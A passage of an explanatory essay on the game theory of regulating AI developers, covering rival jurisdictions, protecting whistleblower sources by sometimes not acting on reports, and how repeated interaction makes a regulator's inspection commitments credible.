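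Rival governments are a harder problem than rival companies. If a developer can move a run to a country without inspections, no domestic inspection rate will deter a violation worth more than the cost of moving. In the weak-penalty example, inspections could deter the violation only if moving cost at least 4. When several governments inspect the same developer, each may also free-ride on the others' inspections. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Without harmonised rules, the theory still applies to developers that can't easily move, perhaps because they depend on large domestic data centres or on government customers.

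### The game is played once

Developers train one model after another, so what a regulator does today affects later runs. The main danger is that acting on information reveals that the regulator has a source. If inspectors arrive the day after someone inside the company contacts them, managers may suspect a whistleblower and restrict what employees can see.

*Strategically Acting on Information* models this problem for a player who always knows what the opponent will do. The opponent thinks the player is only guessing, but becomes more suspicious after each correct guess and ends the game for good once its estimate of the player's success rate passes a limit. Suppose the estimate starts at 25%, as if the opponent had already seen one correct guess in four, and the limit is 50%. The player can guess correctly twice in a row, but a third correct guess would end the game.

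The player should take the third success, which ends the game, if a gain in the next round is worth less than about 62% of the same gain now. Above that threshold, it should miss on purpose every second round to keep the game going forever. With a suspicious opponent who leaves at 20%, the threshold rises to about 86%, because the player has to miss four times for every success.

The same paper describes Lee's *Feigning Ignorance for Long-Term Gains* (2023), an experimental study of a two-round hide-and-seek game. The seeker may be able to see the hider's choice, and the hider can quit after the first round. An informed seeker should use the information at once if the first round has high stakes, but pretend to be ignorant until the second if the stakes are low.

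A regulator can protect a source by deliberately leaving some violations uninspected. With the strong penalty and a 90% signal, it can do this often, because acting on only 22% of "violate" reports is enough to deter the developer. With the weak penalty, it has to act on 89% of them, so it can rarely ignore a report to protect a source. If a single run could cause very large damage, Lee's result for high stakes suggests that the regulator should act immediately.

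The opponent in *Strategically Acting on Information* follows a fixed rule and never considers that the other player might be missing on purpose. The paper acknowledges that a real opponent would probably notice a regular pattern of misses followed by a success. The problem of exposing a source by acting on its information also disappears when the source is not secret. Anthropic and OpenAI know that they have evaluators in their offices, so acting on the evaluators' reports reveals nothing new.

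Repetition can make a regulator's promises credible. Suppose the strong-penalty regulator announces the threshold inspection rate, lets developers verify the draw, and permanently loses its credibility the first time it skips an inspection. Skipping one saves 1 immediately but lowers its average payoff from −0.2 to −1 in every later run. Keeping the promise is better if the chance of another run is at least 56% each time. Under the weak penalty, commitment is worth less, so the chance has to be at least 83%. A regulator that expects the current race to end soon, or that may lose its powers after the next election, would have much less reason to protect its reputation.
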